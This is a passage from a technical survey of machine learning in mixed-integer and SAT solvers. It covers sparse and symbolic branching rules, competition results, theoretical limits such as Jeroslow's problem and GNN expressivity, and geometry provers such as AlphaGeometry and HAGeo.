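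Solver makers have also begun to use GPUs for linear programs. GAMS, which distributes Gurobi with its modelling software, notes that Gurobi 13 includes a linear programming method that can run on a GPU. Artelys' *Xpress release notes* (2025) describe a test version of the same method in FICO's solver, Xpress. If more users run solvers on machines with GPUs, branching networks can use those GPUs too. But if GPUs solve the relaxations faster, t in the inequality above falls, and a slow branching decision becomes harder to make up for.

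### Smaller models and one-line formulas

Bayramoğlu and colleagues asked whether learned branching needs a neural network at all. They started from 101 features, nearly all taken from the studies by Khalil and Gasse and their colleagues, and added squares and pairwise products. They then predicted strong branching scores with a weighted sum of these terms. A method called the lasso chose the weights β by minimising

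½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where yᵢ is a candidate's score, scaled within its node, and xᵢ is its list of terms. The second sum penalises every nonzero weight, so most weights become exactly zero. The resulting models have between about 1,300 and 2,000 weights, while the graph network has 64,000.

The table gives average times in seconds. The researchers trained the network and the first sparse model only on small problems. They trained the second sparse model on problems the same size as its test problems.

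| Problems | SCIP's default | Sparse model | Sparse model, matched size | Network, CPU | Network, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering, medium | 60 | 40 | 41 | 125 | 48 |
| Set covering, large | 1,281 | 1,196 | 1,205 | 3,250 | 1,515 |
| Auctions, medium | 18 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 13 | 11 |
| Auctions, large | 137 | 110 | 103 | 160 | 120 |
| Facility location, medium | 189 | 144 | 147 | 182 | 158 |
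| Facility location, large | 633 | 589 | 561 | 717 | 640 |
| Independent set, medium | 113 | 67 | 45 | 105 | 86 |
| Independent set, large | 1,173 | 974 | 500 | 1,982 | 1,818 |

The first sparse model beat both the default and the network on a GPU in every row, and on the small problems too, even though the network was better at predicting strong branching's choice (62% agreement against 58% on set covering). On large independent-set problems, the sparse model had a lower average time than the default but solved fewer runs, 34 of 100 against 41. Training on large problems raised its total to 40. The matched-size models each learned from only 5 to 47 problems, while the network's training data came from thousands.

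Part of the sparse models' lead may come from how they were implemented. They ran inside SCIP as compiled code, while the network ran through PyTorch, a general machine learning library, and a separate interface to the solver. A faster implementation of the network could change the ranking on medium and large set covering problems, where its trees were 17% to 20% smaller, but could hardly do so on large independent-set problems, where its trees were more than twice as large.

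Without the products and squares, a sparse model solved only 7 of the large independent-set runs. The number of terms mattered less on some families. With about 25 terms, the model averaged 118 seconds on large auctions, still faster than the default.

Kuang and colleagues went further and searched for a single formula. In Symb4CO, a neural network generates formulas one symbol at a time from 91 features, a few constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. Each formula's reward is the share of recorded nodes at which its top candidate has the best strong branching score. Training reinforces only the best formulas in each batch, because the user needs just one. They then ran the ten most accurate formulas in the solver and kept the one that performed best, which the solver can use without the neural network.

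The formula for independent set is

score = 7s₃₆ + 5s₅₆ + s₇₁ − s₂₃ − s₅₂,

where s₃₆ is the 36th feature of the candidate, and so on. A decision with the auction formula takes about 0.08 milliseconds on the largest problems. Symb4CO learned each formula from ten problems, with four more for validation. On the hardest problems, the formulas took 19% less time than SCIP's default on facility location and 26% less on independent set, but they were only level with it on set covering and auctions.

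Kuang and colleagues also trained each method on a single auction problem. On the hardest auctions, the formula averaged 255 seconds and the graph network 1,762, while the default hand-designed rule, which needs no training, took 210. A formula can therefore work without most of the training data, but it won't always beat the default.

In *Deep Symbolic Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang and Li (2024) used the same approach to choose nodes and reported CPU performance comparable to that of GPU-based methods. *Towards General Algorithm Discovery for Combinatorial Optimization* extends the approach to formulas that take the graph of variables and constraints as input.

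The sparse models and formulas are still learned from strong branching, so their success is evidence against needing a large network, but not against learning. On these families, a small calculation seems to capture much of what makes a network's choices useful.

### Replacing the network with random numbers

A more direct test is to leave the search unchanged and replace the network's output with random numbers. Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* on a widely cited 2018 method for finding large independent sets. The method searches a tree of partial solutions but doesn't prove optimality, so it isn't an exact solver.

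The solver's network estimates the probability that each vertex belongs to the best set. The search adds vertices in descending order of probability until it reaches one that an earlier choice rules out, then saves the partial solution and continues from there later. The solver can also use two techniques from KaMIS, a conventional solver for the same problem. One simplifies the graph before the search, and the other improves solutions by making small changes.

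Böther and colleagues tested the method on 500 graphs made from SAT problems, with a limit of 30 seconds. Without the borrowed techniques, the original program found a complete solution for none of the graphs, and their rewritten version did so for two. With the techniques, both versions solved all 500, with solutions averaging about 426 vertices. Replacing the network with random numbers also gave an average of about 426. On small random graphs without the borrowed techniques, the network did slightly better than random numbers, so it had learned something, but this made no difference once the conventional techniques were added.

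The result doesn't apply to every trained search. Böther and colleagues ran the same test on Learning What to Defer, a method trained by reinforcement learning, and its solutions became noticeably worse. With its network, the method took 4 seconds on average to find its best solution on a standard collection of graphs, while KaMIS took 121 seconds.

Branching in an exact solver is also more sensitive to the quality of the choices, as random branching's poor results in Achterberg's comparison show. But random choice does surprisingly well on some problems, as it did in a 2021 competition.

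### Real problems and the 2021 competition

Most results for learned branching come from the same four families of randomly generated problems, usually with some of the solver's features switched off. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on learned methods for combinatorial problems in general for relying on small synthetic test sets, which it argues fail to capture the structure and size of real problems.

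Learned branching has a weaker record on mixed collections of public problems. TreeGate and its successors were mostly slower than SCIP's default or needed more nodes, and Neural Branching hardly improved the proven bound on MIPLIB. In a 2024 talk on his survey with Scavuzzo and colleagues, Andrea Lodi said that models that imitate strong branching specialise in the problems they were trained on and "fail to generalize". Industrial SAT formulas have been similarly difficult for neural networks.

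Lodi replies that many businesses don't need a general rule, because they solve similar problems again and again. He cites power scheduling, where operators solve such problems several times a day and combining learning with MILP gave a twelvefold speed-up.

*The Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Competition (ML4CO)* (Gasse, Bowly and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a 2021 competition that tested this use. Two of the three problem sets came from applications at Google: spreading items evenly over containers, and assigning workloads to as few machines as possible. The third involved planning cargo ships and their stocks. Teams had 10,000 example problems for each of the first two sets. They had 118 for the third and weren't told what the problem was.

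In the branching task, 23 teams controlled which variable SCIP branched on, for up to 15 minutes per problem. Teams scored higher the sooner and further they raised the proven bound. The table shows the winning team's own comparison of its method with random choice and the official baseline model.

| Problems | Random choice | Baseline model | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item placement | 3,301 | 4,938 | 7,562 |
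| Workload assignment | 624,929 | 624,044 | 623,996 |
| Ship planning | 31.1 million | 31.0 million | 32.8 million |

The winning method, which began by imitating strong branching, did much better than the others on item placement. Random choice beat both trained models on workload assignment and beat the baseline on ship planning. The winners suggest that strong branching works badly on workload assignment and, if so, training a network to copy it would not help there.

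The runners-up, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang (2021), in *ML4CO*, used little more than a carefully tuned version of the 2019 graph network. On item placement it scored 7,221 on the validation problems, compared with 3,506 for reliability branching and 3,771 for full strong branching. These scores measure progress on the bound within a fixed time, so doubling the score doesn't mean halving the solving time. Still, this is one of the better results for learned branching on a realistic problem.

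Accuracy again predicted performance poorly. Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang's best item placement network agreed with strong branching on 67% of its recorded nodes, while another agreed on 99% and scored only 6,449. These percentages come from different sets of nodes, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the winners saw the same effect within a single training run. As training continued, agreement rose from 80.3% to 81.0%, but the score on the test problems fell from 5,289 to 4,841. On workload assignment, the network that finished first in the competition agreed with strong branching only 8% of the time, though the ten best teams there scored within 0.2% of one another.

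The winners of the task of finding good solutions relied on classic primal heuristics that they adapted by hand. They studied the 10,000 instances of the item placement problem and noticed that each had ten containers and 105 items, five of them large. Putting two large items in the same container incurred a heavy penalty, so their program first placed the five in separate containers. The historical data were useful here too, but people found the pattern in them and wrote the rule.

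In the third task, teams chose SCIP's parameters before the run. The winners' settings reduced the area between the incumbent's value and the bound over time by a factor of 1.08 to 2.33. Since changing existing settings was enough to achieve this, a learned rule for one family of problems should have to beat a solver tuned for that family. Comparing it only with the default settings gives the learned rule an advantage, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests. Nair and colleagues tuned SCIP for each collection of problems, but most studies of learned branching don't.

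The organisers concluded that machine learning had potential in this area but needed more work before it became relevant for practical use.

### Twenty years of ordinary progress

Solvers have become much faster without neural networks. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared programs from around 2001 with those of 2020. They estimate that computers became about 20 times as fast and MILP algorithms about 50 times as fast, for a total speed-up of about 1,000 times. The figures vary greatly between problems. Koch and colleagues think these figures considerably understate the progress in algorithms, because solvers now finish in seconds many problems that the old programs could not handle.

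A 50-fold improvement over two decades amounts to a little over 20% a year. At that rate, a learned rule that cuts solving time by a third, as Gupta and colleagues' hybrid did on medium set covering problems, equals about two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. SAT solvers have improved similarly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which SAT solvers from 2019, running on hardware from around 1999, solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s did on 2019 hardware.

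The comparison is partly unfair to learned branching, because the 50-fold figure covers every part of the solver and a learned rule changes only one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes such gains to many small improvements. Even a rule that made the same choices as strong branching and took no time to run would make SCIP only about four times as fast, on the generous estimate in the first section. By the standards of solver development, a saving of 20% or 30% from one component would be a respectable contribution if it held on customers' problems, which solver makers check before they change a default.

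### What solver makers ship

The learned components known to have reached commercial solvers mostly choose settings. Lodi's talk lists two that run by default. CPLEX has used its classifier since version 12.10 to decide whether to linearise quadratic objectives. Xpress has used a learned model since version 8.9 to decide how to scale a problem, which means choosing constants to multiply its constraints and variables by so that the arithmetic stays stable. According to FICO's release notes, Xpress 8.13 added a machine learning module that decides whether to keep generating cuts inside the tree. Users can switch it off.

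Unlike a branching network, these models run only rarely, so the time they take hardly matters.

Less is publicly known about the other solvers. Gurobi's code is closed, so outsiders can't rule out that it contains trained parts. SCIP's code is open, and researchers can easily replace its branching rule with their own, as Hou and colleagues did in version 8.0.0 to test programs written by their language model. Such experiments don't make the learned rule part of the standard solver.

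Recent announcements for Xpress emphasise other work. FICO's abstract for ROADEF (2026), a French operations research conference, highlights the GPU method for linear programs and improvements to the MILP engine. The release notes for Xpress 9.0 describe a form of reliability pseudocost branching that adjusts its threshold during the run to limit the time spent on trial branchings.

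## What no branching order can achieve

A branching rule chooses the order in which a solver takes the steps available to it. Training can improve that order but doesn't add a new kind of step. On some problems, a solver needs an enormous number of its usual steps no matter how it orders them, while a single step of another kind would solve the problem.

### A problem on which every order fails

Robert Jeroslow published the standard example in 1974, in *Trivial Integer Programs Unsolvable by Branch-and-Bound*. As Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Branch*, state it, the task is to maximise any linear objective subject to

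2(x₁ + … + xₙ) = n, where n is odd and every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

The left side is always even and the right side is odd, so no solution exists. The relaxation is still feasible, because setting every variable to one half satisfies the constraint.

Suppose n = 41, so the variables must add up to 20.5. The relaxation stays feasible until the solver has fixed 21 variables at the same value, because until then the remaining variables can take fractional values that bring the sum to 20.5. The solver can't close a node in any other way, because it never finds a whole-number solution. Every path from the root to a leaf therefore contains at least 21 splits, and the tree has at least 2²¹ leaves, or about 2.1 million. For general n, the bound is 2^((n+1)/2) leaves.

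The actual tree is much larger, and its size is the same under every rule that splits on single variables. This is because whether a node is infeasible depends only on how many variables the solver has fixed at each value. For n = 41, counting the paths gives about 538 billion leaves. At 10,000 nodes a second, a solver would need more than three years to search the whole tree.

Dividing the constraint by 2 immediately shows that the problem has no solution, since 41 whole numbers can't add up to 20.5. A solver could use this fact in a cut. The sum is at most 20.5 and must be whole, so it is at most 20, and adding that constraint makes the relaxation infeasible. The solver could also branch on the sum, with one child requiring at most 20 and the other at least 21. Both children are infeasible, so the tree has three nodes.

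In the first section's triangle problem with the extra variable *a*, a better order of ordinary splits reduced the tree from 4,095 nodes to 3, so a learned rule could in principle have found the improvement. Jeroslow's problem, by contrast, requires the solver to reason about a sum of variables, which splitting on one variable at a time doesn't allow.

Splitting on sums doesn't make every problem easy either. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) proves lower bounds on tree size even for solvers that can make such splits. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023) gives bounds that grow faster than any polynomial in the problem size.

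### Resolution and the pigeonhole formulas

A solver's proof system is the set of inference steps it can use. Most modern SAT solvers are based on a proof system called resolution, whose main rule derives C ∨ D from the clauses C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x. In the CDCL example from the section on SAT solvers, the solver learned ¬a ∨ ¬b from a conflict between ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c and ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c. Resolving those two clauses on c derives the same clause in one step.

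Resolution steps can derive any clause that a CDCL solver learns from a conflict. When the solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its run therefore contains a resolution proof. If even the shortest resolution proof is very long, the run must be long too, whichever variables the solver or a network chose to branch on.

The pigeonhole formulas, for example, encode the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can sit in n holes without sharing. A variable pᵢⱼ is true if pigeon i sits in hole j. One clause for each pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons prevents the two from sharing it. With ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute these formulas. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) lists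 them among the standard hard examples for resolution.

Counting makes the problem easy. Each of the eleven pigeons sits in at least one hole, so at least eleven variables are true. Each of the ten holes contains at most one pigeon, so at most ten are true. A linear program can combine constraints in this way, so a MILP solver would detect the contradiction at the root if the model had one constraint per hole. If the model instead had a separate constraint for each pair of pigeons in each hole, as in the clauses, setting every variable to one tenth would satisfy the relaxation, and the solver would need cuts or branching.

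### Short proofs that are hard to find

Even when a short proof exists, a solver may be unable to find it quickly. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that finding a resolution proof at most polynomially longer than the shortest one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT itself.

Their argument converts any formula F with at most three literals per clause into a new formula G. Roughly, G encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If F is satisfiable, this claim is false, and a solution of F gives a short refutation of G. The solution makes at least one literal true in every line of the supposed refutation of F, and following these true literals from line to line leads to the last line, which has no literals, a contradiction. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no short refutation. A program that always found nearly shortest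 proofs quickly could therefore decide whether F is satisfiable by checking whether it refutes G quickly.

Such a program would show that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists don't expect this. The result also applies to a solver guided by a network, because that solver is still a program. But it doesn't exclude rules that do well on the formulas people need to solve. Atserias and Müller point out that for tree-shaped proofs, which use each derived clause only once, Beame and Pitassi found a search method that takes only slightly more than polynomial time.

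Branch-and-bound has a similar limit. *Compressing Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2022) cites a proof that finding the smallest tree with single-variable splits is NP-hard. Balcan and colleagues cite a result from 2000 that choosing even an approximately optimal variable at the root is NP-hard, including for SAT.

### How far strong branching is from the best tree

Most learned branching rules imitate strong branching, so what they can achieve depends partly on how close its trees are to the smallest possible size. In *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021) proved that strong branching can produce a tree exponentially larger than the smallest one. They constructed problems with 2n binary variables on which strong branching needs at least 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes, while another tree needs at most 4n + 1. For n = 20, strong branching needs at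 least 2,097,151 nodes and the other tree at most 81.

The small tree splits on some variables that already have integer values in the relaxation. Dey and colleagues prove that every tree that splits only on fractional variables is exponentially large on these problems. Strong branching considers only fractional variables, so networks that choose among the same candidates can't find the small tree, however well they rank them. But the method used to construct this example can require exponentially many constraints, so ordinary models are unlikely to resemble it.

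Strong branching is provably good on other problems, such as vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. Let Γ be the difference between the optimum and the relaxation's value at the root. At the corner points of this relaxation, every variable is 0, ½ or 1. Until a node's value reaches the optimum, strong branching can find a split that raises the value by at least ½ in both children. After 2Γ + 1 such splits, the value exceeds the optimum and the solver can prune. The tree therefore has at most 2^(2Γ+2) nodes, plus a number proportional to the size of the graph. No rule can have a much better guarantee, because on a graph of separate triangles every tree has at least 2^(2Γ+1) − 1 nodes.

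Dey and colleagues also computed the smallest tree exactly for small problems, using a method whose running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. They tested 100 examples of each of ten kinds of problem, all with at most 20 binary variables. The table shows average tree sizes for five of the ten kinds.

| Problem | Smallest tree | Strong branching | Fraction closest to one half | Random choice |
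|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot-sizing | 112 | 131 | 461 | 652 |
| Power planning | 38 | 47 | 55 | 338 |
| Portfolio optimisation | 97 | 171 | 207 | 659 |
| Packing | 25 | 41 | 51 | 60 |
| Vertex cover | 7.1 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 12.2 |

Across all ten kinds of problem, a perfect rule would have made strong branching's trees between 15% and 43% smaller. This suggests that strong branching is a good expert to copy on such problems, though a learned rule could still produce smaller trees. Dey and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for larger problems. About 48% of the splits in the best packing trees were on variables with integer values, compared with 0.2% for lot-sizing, so restricting splits to fractional variables may matter outside artificial examples too.

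### Small errors with large effects

Cheng and Basu studied how badly a nearly perfect imitation of strong branching can perform. Their problems consist of n identical blocks of five variables, and the relaxation's value at the root is 7n above the optimum. In each block where it has not yet branched, the solver can branch on a variable b, which lowers the relaxation's value by 7 in one child and by 7n + 1 in the other. It can also branch on a variable y, which lowers the value by 3 in both children.

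When the solver splits on b, it needs to explore only one child further. After n such splits it reaches the optimum, with a tree of 2n + 1 nodes. If it splits on y instead, both children stay open. Even after one such split in each block, the value is 4n above the optimum, so the solver can't prune anything and the tree has at least 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes. With ten blocks, that is 21 nodes for b and at least 2,047 for y.

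Strong branching makes the right choice here. With ten blocks, b scores 7 × 71 = 497 and y scores 3 × 3 = 9. Suppose a rule splits on y in the first k levels of the tree and copies strong branching after that. It differs from strong branching at only k of the n nodes where strong branching makes a split, yet its tree has at least 2^(k+1) × n/7 nodes. With 70 blocks and k = 10, the rule agrees with strong branching at 60 of those 70 nodes, or 86%, but builds at least 20,480 nodes instead of 141.

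The 86% measures agreement only at the nodes that strong branching visits. In the tree it builds itself, the rule makes the wrong choice at all 1,023 nodes in the first ten levels. This is an extreme case of the distribution shift that DAgger is designed to correct.

Cheng and Basu also prove that a rule can match strong branching's scores to within any ε greater than zero, for every candidate at every node, and still build the large tree where strong branching builds the small one. They shrink the objective until every drop in the relaxation's value is below the small constant that strong branching uses as a minimum. All candidates then have the same score, and strong branching chooses b only because the b variables come first in the list. Adding ε/2 to the score of y reverses the choice. Like the example in the first section, this one depends on ties, so it doesn't show that small errors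 are dangerous when the scores clearly favour one variable.

Tree size can be just as sensitive to cuts. In the problem of k separate triangles, the cuts x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 let the solver finish at the root. Cheng and Basu loosen the limit slightly, for example to 1.01. The cuts still close 98% of the gap between the relaxation's value and the optimum, but every tree is again exponentially large, whatever the branching order. The change is realistic, because solvers often loosen cuts a little to protect against rounding errors. As in Jeroslow's problem, a rounding step would avoid the large tree. The variables are integers, so 1.01 can be rounded down to 1, which would restore the one-node tree.

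In another construction, selecting cuts by bound improvement leads to an exponentially larger tree than selecting them by their distance from the relaxation's solution. The learned cut selectors described earlier are trained on bound improvement.

All these results describe worst cases, using problems built to make the rules fail. Cheng and Basu say their results are consistent with learned rules performing well on particular problem families. In experiments on set covering and facility location, *How hard is learning to cut?* (2025) found that bound improvement was an effective substitute for tree size when training a network to select cuts. Cheng and Basu recommend testing trained rules by slightly changing their scores, breaking ties differently and forcing a few different decisions. A rule whose trees grow sharply under such changes is risky even if it performs well on average.

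### What a graph network cannot distinguish

A network can copy strong branching only if it can represent the scores. Message passing gives two variables the same output if they have the same features, the same kinds of neighbours, and so on outwards through the graph. *Rethinking the Capacity of Graph Neural Networks for Branching Strategy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two problems on which this causes an error. Both have eight 0-1 variables and minimise their sum, and each constraint requires at least one of two variables to be 1. In one problem, the constraints link the variables in a single ring. In the other, six variables form two separate triangles, and two identical constraints link the remaining pair.

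Every variable appears in two constraints, each with one other variable, so the network gives the same output for all of them in both problems, however many parameters it has. Strong branching scores them differently. Fixing a variable in a triangle to either value raises the relaxation's value by ½, so the variable's score is ¼. Fixing a variable in the ring or the pair doesn't change the relaxation's value, so the score is 0.

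Chen and colleagues also identify a class of problems on which message passing can approximate strong branching as closely as desired. Checking whether a problem belongs to this class takes much less time than computing its strong branching scores. Problems with many interchangeable variables are the most likely to fall outside the class. About a quarter of MIPLIB problems have significant symmetry in more than half of their variables, according to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite. Networks that process pairs of vertices can represent strong branching on every problem but require more computation.

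The limit is less strict for networks used inside solvers. The networks in this analysis take only the original constraints, bounds and objective as input, while Gasse and colleagues' 2019 network also receives each variable's value in the current relaxation. The simplex method returns whole-number values for the ring and the pair but one half for each triangle variable, so this feature alone would separate them. *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also notes that additional features can resolve such ambiguities.

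For SAT, Peltonen and Wattenhofer show that networks can even fail to distinguish a satisfiable formula from an unsatisfiable one. Their smallest example has three variables and the conditions

x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃.

The conditions x₁ ≠ x₂, x₁ = x₃ and x₂ ≠ x₃ are all satisfied when x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false. Changing the last condition to x₂ = x₃ makes the formula unsatisfiable. Each condition becomes two clauses of two literals each, and in both versions every literal appears in exactly two clauses. A message-passing network like NeuroSAT therefore gives the same answer for both.

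More powerful networks have the same problem on larger formulas. The Weisfeiler-Leman tests are increasingly strong methods for telling graphs apart, and each one limits what a corresponding type of network can distinguish. Peltonen and Wattenhofer construct pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that even the test comparing groups of n vertices at a time cannot tell apart. The number of variables grows only in proportion to n. As in Jeroslow's problem, the contradiction depends on whether a total is odd or even. The construction resembles the Tseitin formulas, which are hard for resolution, and in both cases the contradiction cannot be detected from any small part of the formula.

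This limit is separate from computational difficulty. One of the tests can distinguish all formulas whose graphs can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing edges, but solving them is still NP-complete. A network that can distinguish these formulas may therefore be unable to solve them.

Peltonen and Wattenhofer tested how often the limit matters. They took satisfiable formulas and required all the literals that an ordinary message-passing network can't distinguish to have the same value. If this made a formula unsatisfiable, no such network could predict a solution to it. Nearly all random formulas stayed satisfiable, and three or four rounds of message passing were usually enough for this. Of 448 formulas from the SAT Competitions of 2020 to 2025, only 234 stayed satisfiable.

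This may help explain why networks have done better on random formulas than on competition ones. But a network inside a solver only needs to give useful hints, so it can still help with the other 214 formulas. The test also doesn't show that a network could learn to solve the ones that passed.

### How many problems it takes to tune a rule

Suppose a network can represent a good rule. It must still learn the rule from a limited number of examples. Balcan and colleagues proved the first bounds on how many problems are enough, for a simple case in which the solver mixes two existing scores:

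score = μ × score₁ + (1 − μ) × score₂, with μ between 0 and 1.

The user tries different values of μ on sample problems and keeps the one that produces the smallest trees on average. With too few samples, that value may do well only by luck.

At any node, each candidate's score is linear in μ, so with n candidates the range of μ from 0 to 1 divides into at most n intervals, and within each interval the same variable scores highest. Repeating this argument down the tree shows that the solver can build at most 2^(n(n−1)/2) × nⁿ different trees for one problem. This number is huge, but the number of samples needed grows only with its logarithm, which is roughly proportional to n².

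If κ is the limit on tree size and m the number of sample problems, the sample average differs from the true average by at most about κ × n/√m, ignoring constant factors and a term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Keeping the error below a tenth of κ requires around 100n² problems, or a million when n = 100. The guarantee covers every possible collection of problems, so a particular application may need far fewer. It applies to strong branching scores but not to pseudocosts, which depend on what happened elsewhere in the tree. For pseudocosts, Balcan and colleagues give a bound that also grows with the permitted tree size.

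They also show that testing a fixed list of values for μ can fail badly. In their example, score₁ is the smaller of the two drops from strong branching and score₂ is the larger. Each problem combines a large copy of Jeroslow's problem with a three-variable copy. Proving either copy infeasible ends the search, so the tree is small if μ makes the solver split on the small copy first.

Balcan and colleagues mix two versions of this problem so that only values of μ in a chosen interval between ⅓ and ½ give small trees on both. Outside that interval, the average tree size grows exponentially with n. Achterberg had compared 0, ½, ⅔, ⅚ and 1 and found ⅚ best, but all five would fail on this mixture. Balcan and colleagues therefore calculate the exact values of μ at which the tree changes and test every interval between them.

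These bounds describe how well results on the samples predict results on new problems, but the best available rule may still be poor. On Jeroslow's original problem, every value of μ gives the same tree, so training data cannot help.

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Branch-and-Cut* (2021) extends the theory to node selection, cuts and more general splits, and *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025) extends it to neural networks. *How hard is learning to cut?* proves that, for many types of model, learning to select cuts that give small trees takes at least as many samples, up to a constant factor, as learning an arbitrary function with the same type of model. For neural networks, this lower bound nearly matches the known upper bounds, so a better analysis could not greatly reduce these worst-case bounds.

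## When the learned part proposes new objects: geometry provers

No branching order helps on Jeroslow's problem, because the solver lacks the right kind of step. Programs that prove theorems in plane geometry get stuck in a similar way. Many proofs use a point that isn't in the original diagram, and a program whose rules only relate existing points can't find such a proof, whatever order it applies the rules in. Since 2024, several teams have trained language models to propose the missing points, so these models add to the solver's options instead of only ranking them.

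### An engine that derives everything it can

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model. One part of the engine applies fixed rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The other part writes equalities between angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and derives further equalities from them. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it derives b = d, because both equal half of a + c.

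The two parts take turns until neither finds anything new, usually within a few seconds to a few minutes. The engine derives every fact its rules can reach, so the order in which it applies the rules affects only the running time. If the theorem isn't among the derived facts, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again.

A useless point wastes time but can't make a false theorem provable, provided the engine's rules are correct. The guarantee is still weaker than an exact solver's, because stopping without a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false.

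### One proof with an extra point

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the process with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. In their example, the engine finds no proof using only A, B and C. The language model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine completes the proof:

1. D is the midpoint of BC, so BD = DC.
2. AB = AC, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three pairs of sides are equal, so the triangles are congruent.
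3. The angles ABD and ACD are therefore equal.
4. D lies on BC, so these are the triangle's angles at B and C.

The theorem doesn't mention D, and no rule about A, B and C alone would produce it. But an ancient proof establishes the theorem without D by comparing triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. Whether a proof needs a new object therefore depends on the engine's rules as well as on the theorem.

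### Learning from random diagrams

Few geometry proofs exist in a form programs can read, so the team generated its own. A program drew nearly a billion random diagrams, and the engine derived the consequences of each. For every conclusion, the program traced which parts of the diagram the proof had used. In one example, the proof that line HA is perpendicular to BC uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to state the conclusion. The program moves D and E from the problem to the solution, and the language model learns to supply them.

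This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which include at least one added point. The language model is small, with 151 million parameters. During a proof search, it proposes 32 constructions at a time, and AlphaGeometry keeps the 512 most promising sequences, each up to 16 constructions long.

The test set, IMO-AG-30, consists of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 2000 and 2022. Trinh and colleagues report these results.

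| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with added points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without extra training on those proofs | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With the trained model's points, the engine solved 11 problems that it could not solve alone, compared with four with the heuristics' points. To match AlphaGeometry's computation, the heuristics ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half per problem. However, the heuristics were a fixed list of templates and may have been a weak baseline. The study did not test random points.

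AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of the data. It also solved 21 with 8 sequences instead of 512. On an easier set of 231 problems, it solved 98.7%, while the heuristics solved 92.2%.

### Algebra in place of new points

Wu's method, published in 1978, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y). The condition AB = AC becomes 4x − 4 = 0, and the condition that the angles at B and C are equal becomes y(2 − 2x) = 0. The second polynomial is −y/2 times the first, so it is zero whenever the first is. This proves the theorem without adding a midpoint. Olympiad problems give much larger systems, which Wu's method simplifies by a fixed procedure.

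Trinh and colleagues had run an existing implementation of Wu's method for up to 48 hours per problem and reported ten solutions. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) translated the problems again by hand and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the 30. On a laptop, they solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds and the other in three minutes.

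Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without a language model, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Adding Wu's method to the full AlphaGeometry system raised its total from 25 to 27. These totals imply that Wu's method solved seven problems that the engine could not. AlphaGeometry had solved five of those seven by adding points, so nearly half of the 11 problems credited to its language model could have been solved with a stronger inference method instead.

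### Random points and simple heuristics

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents HAGeo, a system that does without a language model. HAGeo makes thousands of attempts at each problem, each time adding at most six points and running its own symbolic engine.

HAGeo calculates the diagram's coordinates and uses them to look for points that seem to have special properties, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. It picks at random among the points it finds. HAGeo uses these apparent properties only to choose which points to try, and the engine must still prove the theorem.

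HAGeo's engine solved 15 of the 30 IMO problems on its own, 25 with completely random points and 28 with the heuristics. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 because one of its published proofs assumes that three points lie on a line.

A rough count suggests why random points do so well. A diagram with ten points in general position has 45 midpoints, 360 perpendiculars from a point to a line through two others, and 630 intersections of lines through separate pairs of points, or about 1,000 candidates in total. HAGeo made 4,096 attempts here with six random points each, so at least one attempt will almost certainly include any particular candidate. The chance that at least one attempt includes two particular candidates together is about 11%, and for three it is about 0.04%. The actual chances of finding a proof are better because different points often lead to one, but they still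 fall quickly as a proof needs more points.

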